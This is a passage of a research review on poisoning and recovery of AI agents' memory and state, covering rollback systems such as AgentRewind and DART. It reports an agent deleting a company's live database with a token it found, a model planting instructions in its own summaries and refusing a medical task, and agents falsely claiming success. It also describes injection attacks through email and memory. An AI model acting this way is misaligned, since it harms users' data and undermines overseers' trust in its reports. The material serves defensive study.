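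Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% in a form that implied too much authority, and stored 8.2% with their limits intact. About two thirds of the unauthorised claims that the systems stored were therefore given too much authority.

Zhan and colleagues tested how this affects what agents do by supplying the memory entries directly and giving each agent a task that depended on the claim.

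| What the agent received | Acted when not authorised | Acted when authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in the text and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When agents were given only the claim, they acted on it about equally often whether or not the user had authorised it. The general warning made them act less often in both cases, so it did not help them tell the two apart. Labels did help, because agents could use them to reject unauthorised claims and still act on authorised ones.

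Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system in which a model identified the source of each memory and the harness stored a matching label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of authorised tasks completed rose from 139 to 140. The result is strong, but it covers only one system, and the test assumed that an attacker could not change the record of who said what. Labels also cannot recover information that the system never stored.

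Consolidation can also make uncertain information sound certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory systems that turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated fact. The stored fact can be wrong even without an attacker, because the remark may have been true once and the later correction may never have reached the store. The paper found that, with all five models it tested, one wrong memory could pass through a chain of later steps because the original source was no longer available to check.

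Keeping the original records may help. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents solving a stream of abstract puzzles did better when they could choose to keep, delete or consolidate their records than when they had to consolidate them. Given the choice, they mostly kept the originals. An operator can also compare a suspicious entry against the originals.

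### Can bad text survive a context summary?

Long tasks create a similar problem within a single session, because the harness replaces an overlong context with a summary (compaction). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that in agents such as Codex and Claude Code, each new summary builds on the last, so an early error can carry over into later summaries.

Compaction can also remove a correction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that agents can reread their files after compaction, but they lose a rule that existed only in the conversation if the summary leaves it out. A user's correction often exists only in the conversation. If the summary omits it while the bad entry remains in long-term memory, the agent has only the bad version.

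The summary may also re-enter the context in a trusted position. In the experiments in *RECAP* (2026), the harness inserts it as a new user message. If an injected instruction survived in the summary, it would then appear where the user's own requests normally do.

When Xu and colleagues had a model summarise the conversation before storing it, a planted preference still reached memory in 61% to 64% of trials. Once it was stored, the agents followed it every time. Summarising kept the preference out of memory in some trials but did not weaken its effect when it got in.

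A widely discussed case from late 2026 involved no outside attacker. Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a blog post from a software consultancy, describes a report by OpenAI's alignment team about an unreleased model. During training, the model occasionally wrote instructions into its own summaries that were meant to change its later behavior. According to Convective, the model ignored the most blatant ones when it resumed work, but it followed one that limited the length of its answer and ruled out using tools, and it briefly refused a medical research task.

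OpenAI reportedly called the behaviour extremely rare, linked it partly to a software bug and found no cases in the final training run. The incident is therefore not evidence of how often a stranger's injection survives compaction. But it suggests that a filter that checks only for obvious attempts to override instructions could miss successful injections because they look like normal parts of a task.

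### Can the operating system protect memory?

Many agents that run on a user's own computer keep their memory in ordinary files, so the operating system could in principle block or record harmful changes. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised the agent and could use its normal permissions.

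They classify attacks by target, mechanism, size and timing. An attack can target the agent's memory, instructions or configuration. It can change, add or delete content, or make a file unreadable. The size of the change ranges from a whole file to four bytes or fewer. The attacker can make the change in a single write, in writes hidden in busy or quiet periods, or in many small writes over a long time. The experiments covered only single writes.

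To test ways of preventing corruption, Chen, Denis and colleagues tried six methods of changing a memory file. The agent could still replace or delete the file when it was read-only. Three stronger controls blocked all six methods, but they also blocked legitimate updates, so the agent could no longer add to its memory.

Detection involved a similar trade-off. The researchers tested detectors on 55 attacks and 60 clean runs. The two detectors in the last rows of the table rely on the size and timing of writes, so they applied to only 23 of the attacks.

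| Detector | Attacks flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies rules to system events | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Statistical model adjusted for the type of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

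AIDE flagged all 32 clean runs in which the agent changed its stored state and none of the 28 in which the agent left that state unchanged. It was detecting changes to the files, which are a normal part of using memory.

The underlying problem is that an attack and a legitimate update can look identical to the operating system. Let *π*(*w*) be what a detector can see about a write *w*, such as the account that made it, the file, the type of operation and the size of the change. If a malicious write *a* and a legitimate write *b* satisfy

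*π*(*a*) = *π*(*b*),

then any rule based only on that information must treat them the same way. For example, the agent might add one line to its memory file with a supplier's correct account number, or one line of the same length with the attacker's. Tracing where the write came from did not solve this. In 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, the system could always identify the file and show that the agent had changed it, but that was equally true of both groups. To tell the two apart, a defence would need other information, such as the content of the entry, its source or whether the user had approved the change.

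### When does a backup help?

Restoring a backup removes a corrupted memory entry only if the backup was made before the entry appeared. Suppose the harness backs up an agent's memory every midnight. A bad entry appears at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and the user discovers it at noon on Friday. The three most recent backups all contain the entry, and the last clean one dates from the start of Tuesday. Restoring that one discards three and a half days of legitimate memories, including any corrections the user made in that time.

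More frequent backups would save some of the work done before the corruption on Tuesday, but not what the agent learned between then and Friday. If nobody knows when the corruption began, the operator may have to restore an older backup and lose more work. If the harness keeps only three days of backups, there may be no clean one left. An attack spread over many small writes would be even harder to undo, because an early backup might already contain part of it.

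Chen, Denis and colleagues showed that recovery also depends on who can change the backups. When the agent's own account could reach them, a compromised agent could destroy them, leaving nothing to restore. Backups under a separate account survived, and in a further test, restoring them reversed all eight attacks byte for byte. But the researchers knew in advance which backup was clean, so they did not test how an operator would choose one.

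Each restoration in their main backup test also discarded one legitimate update, because the researchers had added exactly one after the backup. Real losses depend on the work. Across 236 clean runs, the median run changed one memory, instruction or configuration file, while the average for different kinds of work ranged from 0.15 to 2.09. Restoring one session may therefore cost little, but these figures do not show how much an agent would lose over days or weeks. (Rollback during a task raises further problems, because the files and the context must also match.)

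### How well does memory repair work?

Deleting the bad entry usually works when someone knows which one it is. *MemPoison* (2026) removed a known malicious entry from the store, then reran the search and generated the answer again. More than 90% of the corrupted answers became clean at each of the three attack levels tested. This test measures behaviour directly but leaves out the difficult step of finding the entry.

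Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested whether agents could repair corrupted memory without losing good memories. They used 310 cases with two agent harnesses, four memory systems and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3). After a malicious entry had reached memory, they asked the agent to repair its memory without telling it which entry was malicious. A repair succeeded only if the malicious content was gone or harmless and every required good memory remained.

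Agents dealt with the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the required good memories in only 56.1%. In most failures, they removed the bad content and lost something useful with it. Results varied widely even with the same model and memory system. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the success rate was 93.3% in one harness and 24.0% in the other.

These figures describe the store's contents, not how the agent behaved afterwards. Each repair began from a copy of the memory made just after the bad entry arrived, before the agent had used that entry in a later task. An entry in use for weeks might have produced others, which would probably make it harder to repair.

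Recording where each entry came from makes it easier to know what to delete. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 malicious entries of five kinds. The score rewards removing bad entries (*E*), keeping useful ones (*K*) and preventing the bad ones from coming back (*R*), using the formula

score = [2*EK* / (*E* + *K*)] × *R*.

Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping the whole memory scores zero because *K* is zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the entries were plausible false statements with no obvious signs of an attack. The best method still missed one of the five kinds of entry, those in which malicious and legitimate content were entangled.

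Source records also help agents that regularly discard less useful memories. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), about 80% of attacks succeeded when the agent judged entries only by how useful they seemed, because malicious entries could appear very useful. When the agent also considered each entry's source, no attacks succeeded, even with 15 malicious entries. Malicious entries that got into memory fell to a fifth of their earlier level within three rounds, while genuine ones stayed. When the attacker could forge the source, 30% of attacks succeeded with 15 entries. The models were small and several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

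Selective deletion becomes less effective as malicious entries accumulate. *MemAudit* (2026) tries to find entries that have an unusual influence on the agent's behaviour, and reports that this works when only a few entries are malicious. Beyond a certain number, malicious entries support one another and look less unusual as a group, and removing one leaves others that lead to the same behaviour. The paper suggests that restoring an earlier version of the whole memory may then be better, even though this discards legitimate memories.

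In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found few studies of whether behaviour stays normal once an agent starts adding to its memory again, or of how to repair entries derived from a bad one. They also point out that it is harder to prove that a repair has succeeded than that an attack has. An attack succeeds if a bad entry affects the agent by any one route, but a repair has to close every route by which that entry, or anything derived from it, could affect the agent again.

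## When does returning to an earlier checkpoint restore the task?

Returning to a checkpoint restores the task if the checkpoint covers everything the agent changed and the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. When the agent has only read data, restoring the conversation may be enough. If it has sent a message or deleted a file, someone also has to reverse that change, which is sometimes impossible.

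### Three types of drift

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, classify drift by whether the agent changed anything while off task and whether the cause is still there. They divide each step *i* of a run into reads, which leave the outside world as it was, and writes *W*ᵢ, which change it. If the agent leaves the task at step *d*, the drift is read-only when

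*W*ᵢ = ∅ for every *i* ≥ *d*.

Read-only drift is Type I if its cause has passed and Type II if its cause remains. Drift with at least one write is Type III. (Finding *d* requires knowing all the acceptable ways to do the task, which is difficult for open-ended agents.)

In a Type I case, the assistant booking a meeting with a supplier misreads the supplier's email and starts looking through old invoices instead of checking the proposed times. The email contained no instruction to do this, and the assistant hasn't changed anything. If the harness restores the conversation to the point before the mistake, the assistant will probably read the email correctly the second time.

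In a Type II case, the email contains an injected instruction to find the confidential price list and send it to a stranger. The harness stops the assistant after it searches for the list but before it sends anything. Restoring the conversation removes the instruction from the context but leaves the email in the inbox. The assistant still needs the supplier's proposed times, so it will open the same email and read the same instruction. It needs a warning from the failed attempt to avoid following the instruction again.

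In a Type III case, the assistant has already sent the list. Restoring the earlier conversation doesn't retrieve the list, and it removes the assistant's record of sending it. After a reversible write, such as the bogus calendar entry, the assistant could undo the change, return to the earlier conversation and carry on. El Hamraoui and colleagues argue that if even one write is irreversible, no fully automatic recovery is safe and a person should take over.

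By their definition, whether a write is irreversible also depends on what the agent knows at the time of recovery, so an agent with permission to make a change may still be unable to undo it. Suppose the assistant overwrote the notes on an existing calendar entry. It could restore the old notes if it had read them first, but if it hadn't and the calendar keeps no history, they are lost. The order of recovery matters too, because a harness that restores the conversation before the calendar entry may delete the only copy of the old notes.

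Distinguishing reads from writes also requires care. A web request that sends private data to a stranger's server may look like a read, but the agent cannot undo the disclosure.

### Searching backwards for the start of the drift

Before it rolls back, a harness needs to know where the drift began and whether the agent wrote anything. El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small language model to work this out from the record of the run. The model is separate from the agent and plays five roles, which they arrange as the nodes of a graph:

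1. Classify drift: decide whether a step fits the task.
2. Detect operations: if the step does not fit, list its successful writes and off-task reads.
3. Search documentation: name the applications that the writes affected, so that the harness can fetch their documentation.
4. Evaluate risk: use the documentation to sort the writes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. Decide: roll back to the step before the drift, or send a report to a person.

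The search starts at a suspected step and moves back one step at a time. If an off-task step contains no writes, the model skips the documentation and risk checks. A single step that looks on-task is weak evidence that the drift had not yet begun, so the search ends when a set number of consecutive steps look on-task. The model then makes its decision.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications such as email, music and payments. They diverted the agent from its task by inserting a malicious instruction into its message history. The recovery model was either the same model as the agent or a trained version of Granite 3.3 2B, a very small IBM model. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

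| Agent and type of drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by Granite | Recovery by agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Type I | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, Type II | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Type II | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

With GPT-4o as the agent, recovery restored most of the performance lost to drift. The small model needed its training, since an untrained Granite restored none of the Type I tasks. But a single task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and GPT-4o's score without drift differed by 7.2 points between the two experiments, so small differences are weak evidence. Both agents are 2024 models that failed most of the tasks even without drift.

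GPT-4o mini recovered less well from Type II drift. According to El Hamraoui and colleagues, it often failed to use the warning after the rollback. A note about the failed attempt therefore helps only if the agent is capable enough to act on it.

El Hamraoui and colleagues did not test recovery from Type III drift. Their system sends every case with an off-task write to a person, even when the agent could easily undo the write. This is cautious, but an agent that edits files or manages a calendar writes constantly, so it might often need a person. There is also little evidence that the model correctly sorts reversible writes from irreversible ones. Another language model scored the sorting, and training raised the average score only from 0.72 to 0.78. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that this judge may not notice when the model invents an undo operation that the application does not have.

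The system also relies on an outside detector to supply the suspected start of the drift. As the algorithm is written, it searches only backwards from that step, so it can miss later actions even when the detector is right. Suppose the assistant reads the malicious email at step 3, sends the price list at step 4 and continues off task until step 9. If the detector returns step 9, the search works back through step 4 and finds that the list was sent. If the detector correctly returns step 3, the search never examines step 4 and may approve a rollback as though nothing had been sent.

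El Hamraoui and colleagues also assume that once drift starts, every later step is off task. They acknowledge that real agents may alternate between drifting and doing the task. Suppose the assistant sends the list at step 4, checks the calendar at steps 5 to 7, and drifts again at steps 8 and 9. A search that works backward from step 9 and stops after three on-task steps will end at step 5 and miss the list sent at step 4.

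### Restoring the files with the conversation

When an agent's writes are changes to files on a computer that the harness controls, the harness can reverse them without a separate undo operation for each. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, do this by saving the agent's conversation and its files together. Before each model decision, the harness records a checkpoint

*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ),

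where *c*ₜ is the context and *s*ₜ is the state of the workspace, the folder in which the agent works. Because the two come from the same moment, a restored conversation will not describe files that no longer exist.

The agent decides when to return to an earlier checkpoint. One tool lists up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each, and another returns the agent to the one it chooses. The agent also writes a note for its restored self about what went wrong and what to try instead. The harness restores the context and the workspace, then adds this note and any from earlier rewinds. It copies the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it does not repeat their effects on outside services.

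To test this, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. The run ends when all requirements pass, or when the same requirement is the first to fail in five consecutive submissions.

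The experiment compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. In the first, the agent continued from where it was. In the second, it restarted from the original files with a record of its previous failures. In the third, called safety review, the agent continued as usual, but a small separate model checked each action and blocked those it classified as unsafe. The table shows the average success rate over three runs.

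| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, though neither is among the newest. The safety review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, much as some injection guards prevent agents from finishing legitimate tasks. The review also blocked an action whenever the reviewing model's reply was unreadable.

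One task shows why a partial rewind can work better than either continuing or restarting. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomy files and catalogue a set of images. Six of the images were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. But the catalogue program overwrote them with valid images when it ran with the wrong setting.

The agent that continued made this mistake after repairing the library. It later created new broken files, but they did not match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting restored the original files but discarded the repairs, and after 26 restarts the agent still had not met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, then returned to the moment just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the original files and kept the repairs. The agent then used its note to choose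 the right setting and met all ten requirements.

### Why the files and the notes both matter

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and tested GPT-5.4 again.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without notes from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent that continued without a rewind succeeded 62.2% of the time, and two of these partial rewinds did worse. Restoring the conversation but not the files did more harm than leaving the agent where it was, because the agent returned to a point before its mistake while the effects of the mistake remained. The same problem occurs in Type III drift.

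Without notes, the agent probably repeated many of its mistakes. The researchers had set the model to favour its most likely output at every step, so restoring exactly the same text and files would tend to produce the same decision. A mistake can therefore recur even when the inbox contains no malicious email, which makes it hard to tell in advance whether the cause of a drift has passed.

It is fairer to test recovery from a state where the agent has already failed. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and restarted each from the same failed state, once with AgentRewind and once without. Both times, they gave the agent a record of the failure and asked it to try something different. The agent recovered in 30% of cases with AgentRewind and 8% without it, a clear advantage, although most runs still failed.

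The main results may overstate how much AgentRewind would help elsewhere. Its developers also built MettleBench, and they say one of the two main sources of its difficulty is operations that are hard to undo. This suits a method that restores files, although every task can also be solved without rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 83.1% with AgentRewind, 78.7% when it continued and 70.8% when it restarted. The advantage over continuing was about four tasks.

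MettleBench also gives the agent feedback on when its work has failed and why, which makes it much easier to know when to rewind. Without such feedback, an agent that accepts a plausible but wrong tool result may never try to rewind. The researchers also did not limit the time or tokens that each strategy could use, so part of AgentRewind's advantage may come from extra work.

*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) limited each agent to 60 model calls per task. The tasks came from four environments: two puzzle games, a simulated household and a set of simulated science experiments. Simply giving an agent the ability to rewind helped little and sometimes did harm. An agent with a basic prompt did slightly worse in all four environments when it could rewind. In the household, for example, its score fell from 35.0% to 34.2%.

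Ye and colleagues then trained agents both to choose better actions after a rewind and to write more useful notes. They rewarded a note according to how much further the agent got on the new attempt than on the abandoned one. On the puzzle game MineSweeper, the trained agent succeeded in 58.8% of cases without rewinding and 63.5% with it. When it could make up to three attempts guided by its notes, its success rate rose to 95.3%, compared with 70.8% for the best other method under the same rules. The games suit this approach because the software can restore their entire state, so the result is weak evidence about agents that send messages or make purchases.

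Notes that an agent carries back to an earlier checkpoint can also mislead it. If the agent creates a file, notes that the file exists, and then returns to a checkpoint from before it created the file, the note is false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that AgentRewind does not explicitly track whether such information is still valid after a rewind. The paper proposes restoring claims about the current state to their earlier values along with the checkpoint, while letting the agent keep general lessons.

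AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, and it leaves out some of the material there, such as stored passwords and the internal records of the version-control system Git. It cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services. For example, it would restore a report that the agent deleted from its own folder, but it could not recall a price list that the agent emailed to a stranger.

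### Can an agent undo changes to its own harness?

Some agents edit the software around them, for example by changing their own prompts, adding tools or adjusting settings. An edit may improve the agent's work at first but cause problems later, so an operator may want to remove it without losing everything that came after it.

Even a simple edit can be awkward to undo, because the right way to undo it depends on the state before the edit. Suppose an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds. If the limit was previously 30 seconds, the system can restore that value only if it saved it before the edit. If the setting didn't exist before, the system should delete it.

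Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, turn this into a test. Let *s* be the state of the harness, *m* the edit, *w*(*s*) the information saved beforehand, and *r*(*s*) a record of anything the edit created, such as an open network connection. An undo program *u* then produces

*ŝ* = *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *r*(*s*)).

The edit passed in that state if *ŝ* matched *s* in everything the test tracked, which excluded details such as timestamps. To count as recoverable, the edit had to pass in at least 19 of 20 hidden states similar to the original and at least 19 of 20 with larger differences. A separate check recorded what the edit had changed, so the model could not pass by leaving some effects out of its own list.

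Across 600 simulated tasks, the model produced 478 edits that improved the harness. Of these, 197 (41.2%) failed the recoverability test. A developer who keeps every edit that raises performance could therefore collect many that are hard to remove.

Sah and colleagues then asked a model to repair the undo programs without changing the edits themselves. The main repair experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model. With the original set of undo operations and general feedback about what had failed, it repaired none of the 197. The failures had two main causes:

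- In 143 cases, a reference solver found a working undo only when it had extra operations, such as ones to restore files. With those operations, the model repaired 142 of the 143.
- In 48 cases, the original operations were enough, but the model needed to know exactly which parts of the state still differed. With that information, it repaired 38 of the 48.

The solver failed on the other six. With the extra operations and only general feedback, the model repaired 180 of the 197 in total. More detailed feedback lowered the number to 167, but a second model did not show the same drop. The results suggest that developers should check whether an agent has the operations it needs to undo its edits before asking it to try again.

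In a further set of 300 tasks, Sah and colleagues increased the number of states used to check an undo program during repair from 2 to 20. The rate of false acceptances fell from 16.8% to zero, but the rate of successful repair also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Simply saving a copy of whatever an edit changed worked better than EvoUndo. Sah and colleagues compared the two when the system had to undo one edit while keeping other changes. If the other changes affected different parts of the harness, the saved copies worked in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. If they affected the same part, the figures were 159 and 131. There were no cases in which only EvoUndo succeeded. A saved copy is therefore the better choice where the system can make one, but even that worked only about half the time when changes overlapped. (Later work that depends on a rolled-back step is a problem for any form of rollback.)

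All of these edits took place in a simulated harness. Sah and colleagues did not model outside services, and they note that irreversible effects would need some form of compensation instead.

### When only an outside service can undo the damage

Agents often change systems that belong to someone else, such as a bank's records or a cloud provider's storage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing effects on the outside world. It finds that few systems offer any kind of rollback, and that undoing outside effects is the rarest kind.

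Some systems try to roll back both the agent's computer and the services it uses. *Planarian* (2026) argues that a rollback must keep local files, remote data and the agent's context consistent with one another. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the system saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, then carries out those actions during a rollback. The compensating action for a hotel booking might be a cancellation, but the hotel may charge a fee or refuse, so the result still depends on the outside provider.

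Rolling back can also cause duplicate payments, because the restored agent may have no record of the first payment. *ACRFence* (2026) explains that the agent may word the new request slightly differently, so the bank may treat it as a separate transaction. None of the 12 major agent frameworks the paper examined ensured that each tool call would take effect exactly once.

Recovery can depend heavily on the cloud provider, as a case at PocketOS shows. The small company, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, the agent deleted the company's main database with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. SC Media reported that the agent had run into a problem with login details in a test environment and used an access token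 with broad permissions to delete the live storage volume, which also held the backups.

There was no attacker, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Railway's account of the incident, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found the token on the user's computer and treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it.

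The agent could not reverse this write. Restoring its conversation and local files would not have brought back the database. Railway's staff had options that the agent lacked, and they recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete and quoted the founder's confirmation. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up their own, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the company used them here.

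SC Media reports that Railway's team restored the data within an hour. But the founder announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion, so the hour is probably how long the restoration took, not how long PocketOS was without its data.

On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that it had since changed the interface so that deletions made through it can also be undone for 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups. If an agent made the same request now, the deletion could be undone if someone noticed it within two days.

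## What must a system record to know where it can safely resume?

A scheduling assistant searches three people's calendars for times when everyone is free, then picks one and sends the invitations. Afterwards, the harness detects that the search used out-of-date calendar data. It can restore the checkpoint from before the search and run the search again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new results may not include the time on them.

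*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a checkpoint is not enough. The harness also needs a record of which later steps used the result it is about to discard, and whether those steps have already taken effect. Other systems record proof that earlier steps were finished, or the protections an action still requires after the agent changes its plan.

### What makes a point safe to resume from?

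DART is a recovery system for agents that follow a finite-state machine, which is a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. Yang and colleagues describe such an agent as

*G* = (*S*, *A*, *δ*, *M*, *H*),

where *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions, *δ* the permitted moves, *M* the agent's current memory or context, and *H* a log of its steps. Each log entry gives the state before the step, the action, the state after it and any change to *M*. (Open-ended work may not fit such a fixed set of states.)

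DART rolls back one subtask instance at a time, written

*I* = (*k*, *η*, *o*),

where *k* is the kind of subtask, *η* is the particular item it concerns, and *o* counts how many times the agent has worked on that item. If the assistant fills a Friday slot and later reopens it, the two instances differ only in *o*. When Yang and colleagues removed this counter, 20 of 291 instances became ambiguous. In one test, restoring the older of two matching instances would have erased a later correction to the Friday slot.

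The harness may resume from a point within an instance only if the point is a recoverable boundary, which means that it passes four tests:

- **Decidable:** the harness can tell exactly which instance the point belongs to.
- **Closed:** the subtask has produced a complete result that later steps can use. A route planner still waiting for the user to choose a stop fails this test, even if its program allows it to move on.
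- **Separable:** resuming there repeats work only within that instance.
- **Controllable:** the rules for the subtask's outside effects allow a rollback to that point.

When a tool reports an error, DART goes through four steps:

1. Identify the failed instance.
2. Check which points in that instance pass the four tests.
3. Collect the checkpoints saved at those points, along with the one from the start of the instance.
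4. Rule out any checkpoint whose restoration would undermine a completed later step or cross a forbidden outside effect, then restore the most recent one left.

If any step fails, the harness reruns the whole task.

The last step depends on a record of what each instance read and wrote. Let *W*(*I*) be everything that instance *I* may have written and *R*(*I*) everything it may have read. A later instance *I*₂ depends on an earlier one *I*₁ if

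*W*(*I*₁) ∩ *R*(*I*₂) ≠ ∅.

The calendar search wrote the possible times and the invitation step read them, so DART would not roll back the search alone. The lists err on the side of including too much, so DART may also block some rollbacks that would have been safe.

A full rerun is safe only if something also deals with the invitations already sent. Otherwise, the three people may receive second invitations, just as a blind retry can pay an invoice twice. Yang and colleagues, however, describe a full rerun as always safe.

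*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses a similar record of dependencies to undo the later work instead. It stores a compensating action *C*ᵢ for each operation *T*ᵢ. If *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁ to undo the completed operations in reverse order. In the scheduling example, it could cancel the invitations before searching again, although people may already have read them.

### Why a possible rollback can still be wrong

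Many harnesses can restore any checkpoint they have saved. Yang and colleagues prove that this is unsafe when later work stays in place. Suppose instance *I*₁ produces a result, and instance *I*₂ uses it and finishes. If the harness then rolls back *I*₁ but not *I*₂, the result of *I*₂ depends on a result that is no longer part of the agent's history, and a new attempt at *I*₁ may produce something different. A harness that allows every such rollback therefore cannot guarantee an outcome that a valid run could have produced. To guarantee one, it must block the rollback, roll back both instances, or cancel or compensate for *I*₂.

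The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, namely that the result of *I*₂ depends on the output of *I*₁. Such a rollback can still end well, since a second calendar search might return the same time. Yang and colleagues sometimes claim that a permissive harness *will* produce invalid results, but their theorem shows only that it *can*.

### How well does DART work?

Yang and colleagues tested DART with language-model agents on route planning, schedule forms and fault diagnosis. The table shows medians for failures that occurred after the agent had completed work that needed to be kept.

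| Task | Full rerun | DART | Return to start of failed subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 18 actions, 25.8 seconds | 1 action, 2.5 seconds | Always failed |
| Schedule forms | 29 actions, 34.7 seconds | 1 action, 1.1 seconds | Always failed |
| Fault diagnosis | 16.5 actions, 21.2 seconds | 2 actions, 2.1 seconds | Always failed |

DART and the full rerun both succeeded every time, so DART's advantage over a rerun is that it saves work. A simpler method that restored one of a few fixed checkpoints also succeeded every time in route planning and fault diagnosis, where it repeated four and five actions respectively. It was not tested on schedule forms, where no suitable checkpoint remained after the agent submitted the form. For ordinary failures, DART repeated the same number of actions as the simpler local methods.

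They also compared DART with a recovery system they had built on LangGraph, a popular agent framework that can save and restore checkpoints. The LangGraph system failed in one of the four comparisons, which involved schedule forms with later work already completed, while DART succeeded by repeating one action. Both systems succeeded in the other three, and the LangGraph system was faster. It also completed every run in a separate set of schedule tasks that mixed the two types of failure. These results show that saved checkpoints don't guarantee a safe recovery, but they don't show that LangGraph often fails.

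A safety audit covered 47 possible rollbacks in five kinds of task. DART allowed 35, none of which proved unsafe, and blocked 12, all of which would have been unsafe. This is encouraging but not conclusive. If 8% of the rollbacks DART allows were unsafe, a sample of 35 would still contain no unsafe ones about one time in twenty. Also, no independent reviewers checked the rules that defined a safe result.

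Keeping the record took less than 50 milliseconds per run, and the saved snapshots reached about 15 kilobytes. Human review takes more effort. People have to check the boundaries, what each subtask reads and writes, and which effects the harness may roll back. In the only timed session, one author took 27 minutes to do this for schedule forms.

DART handles only failures that produce a visible signal, such as a timeout or a missing input. Out-of-date calendar data usually produces no such signal, so in the opening example DART could act only after something else had found the problem.

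### How can the harness know that a step is finished?

A harness that resumes at step 7 assumes that the first six steps are done. The agent's claim that they are done is poor evidence, since agents often report success they did not achieve. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) replaces that claim with tests that the harness can run.

A language model first turns the user's goal into a series of states, each with an executable test. For a programming task, a test might check that a file exists or that the program gives the right output. The harness stores the plan and all progress in one file, then starts a new session for each step. In each session, the agent reads the file, does one piece of work and runs the test, moving on only if the test passes. If the test keeps failing, the run stops without reporting success.

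The context stays about the same size however long the task takes. If a session crashes before updating the file, the next session tries again from the same file. But if the crashed session had already sent an email, the next one may send it again.

Deng proves that the system never falsely reports success if three assumptions hold:

1. A test passes only when its condition is true.
2. The system can report success only after every test on its path has run and passed.
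3. The conditions together imply that the user's goal is met.

If the system reports success, the second assumption implies that every test has passed. The first assumption then implies that every condition is true, and the third implies that the goal is met.

The third assumption is the hardest to ensure, because a language model writes the plan. In early trials, a weak model changed the filename "hello.py" to "hellopy.py" and left out some of the user's requirements. The agent passed every test in the faulty plan without doing what the user had asked. Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before work begins. The audit searches for missing filenames and tests, then uses a language model to look for less obvious gaps.

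Deng compared the system with Reflexion, in which the agent reflects on its failures, and StateFlow, which uses a state machine but can report success without a passed test. Each system made 1,050 runs on 70 programming tasks with three small or mid-range models.

| System | Correctly reported success | Falsely reported success | False reports as share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
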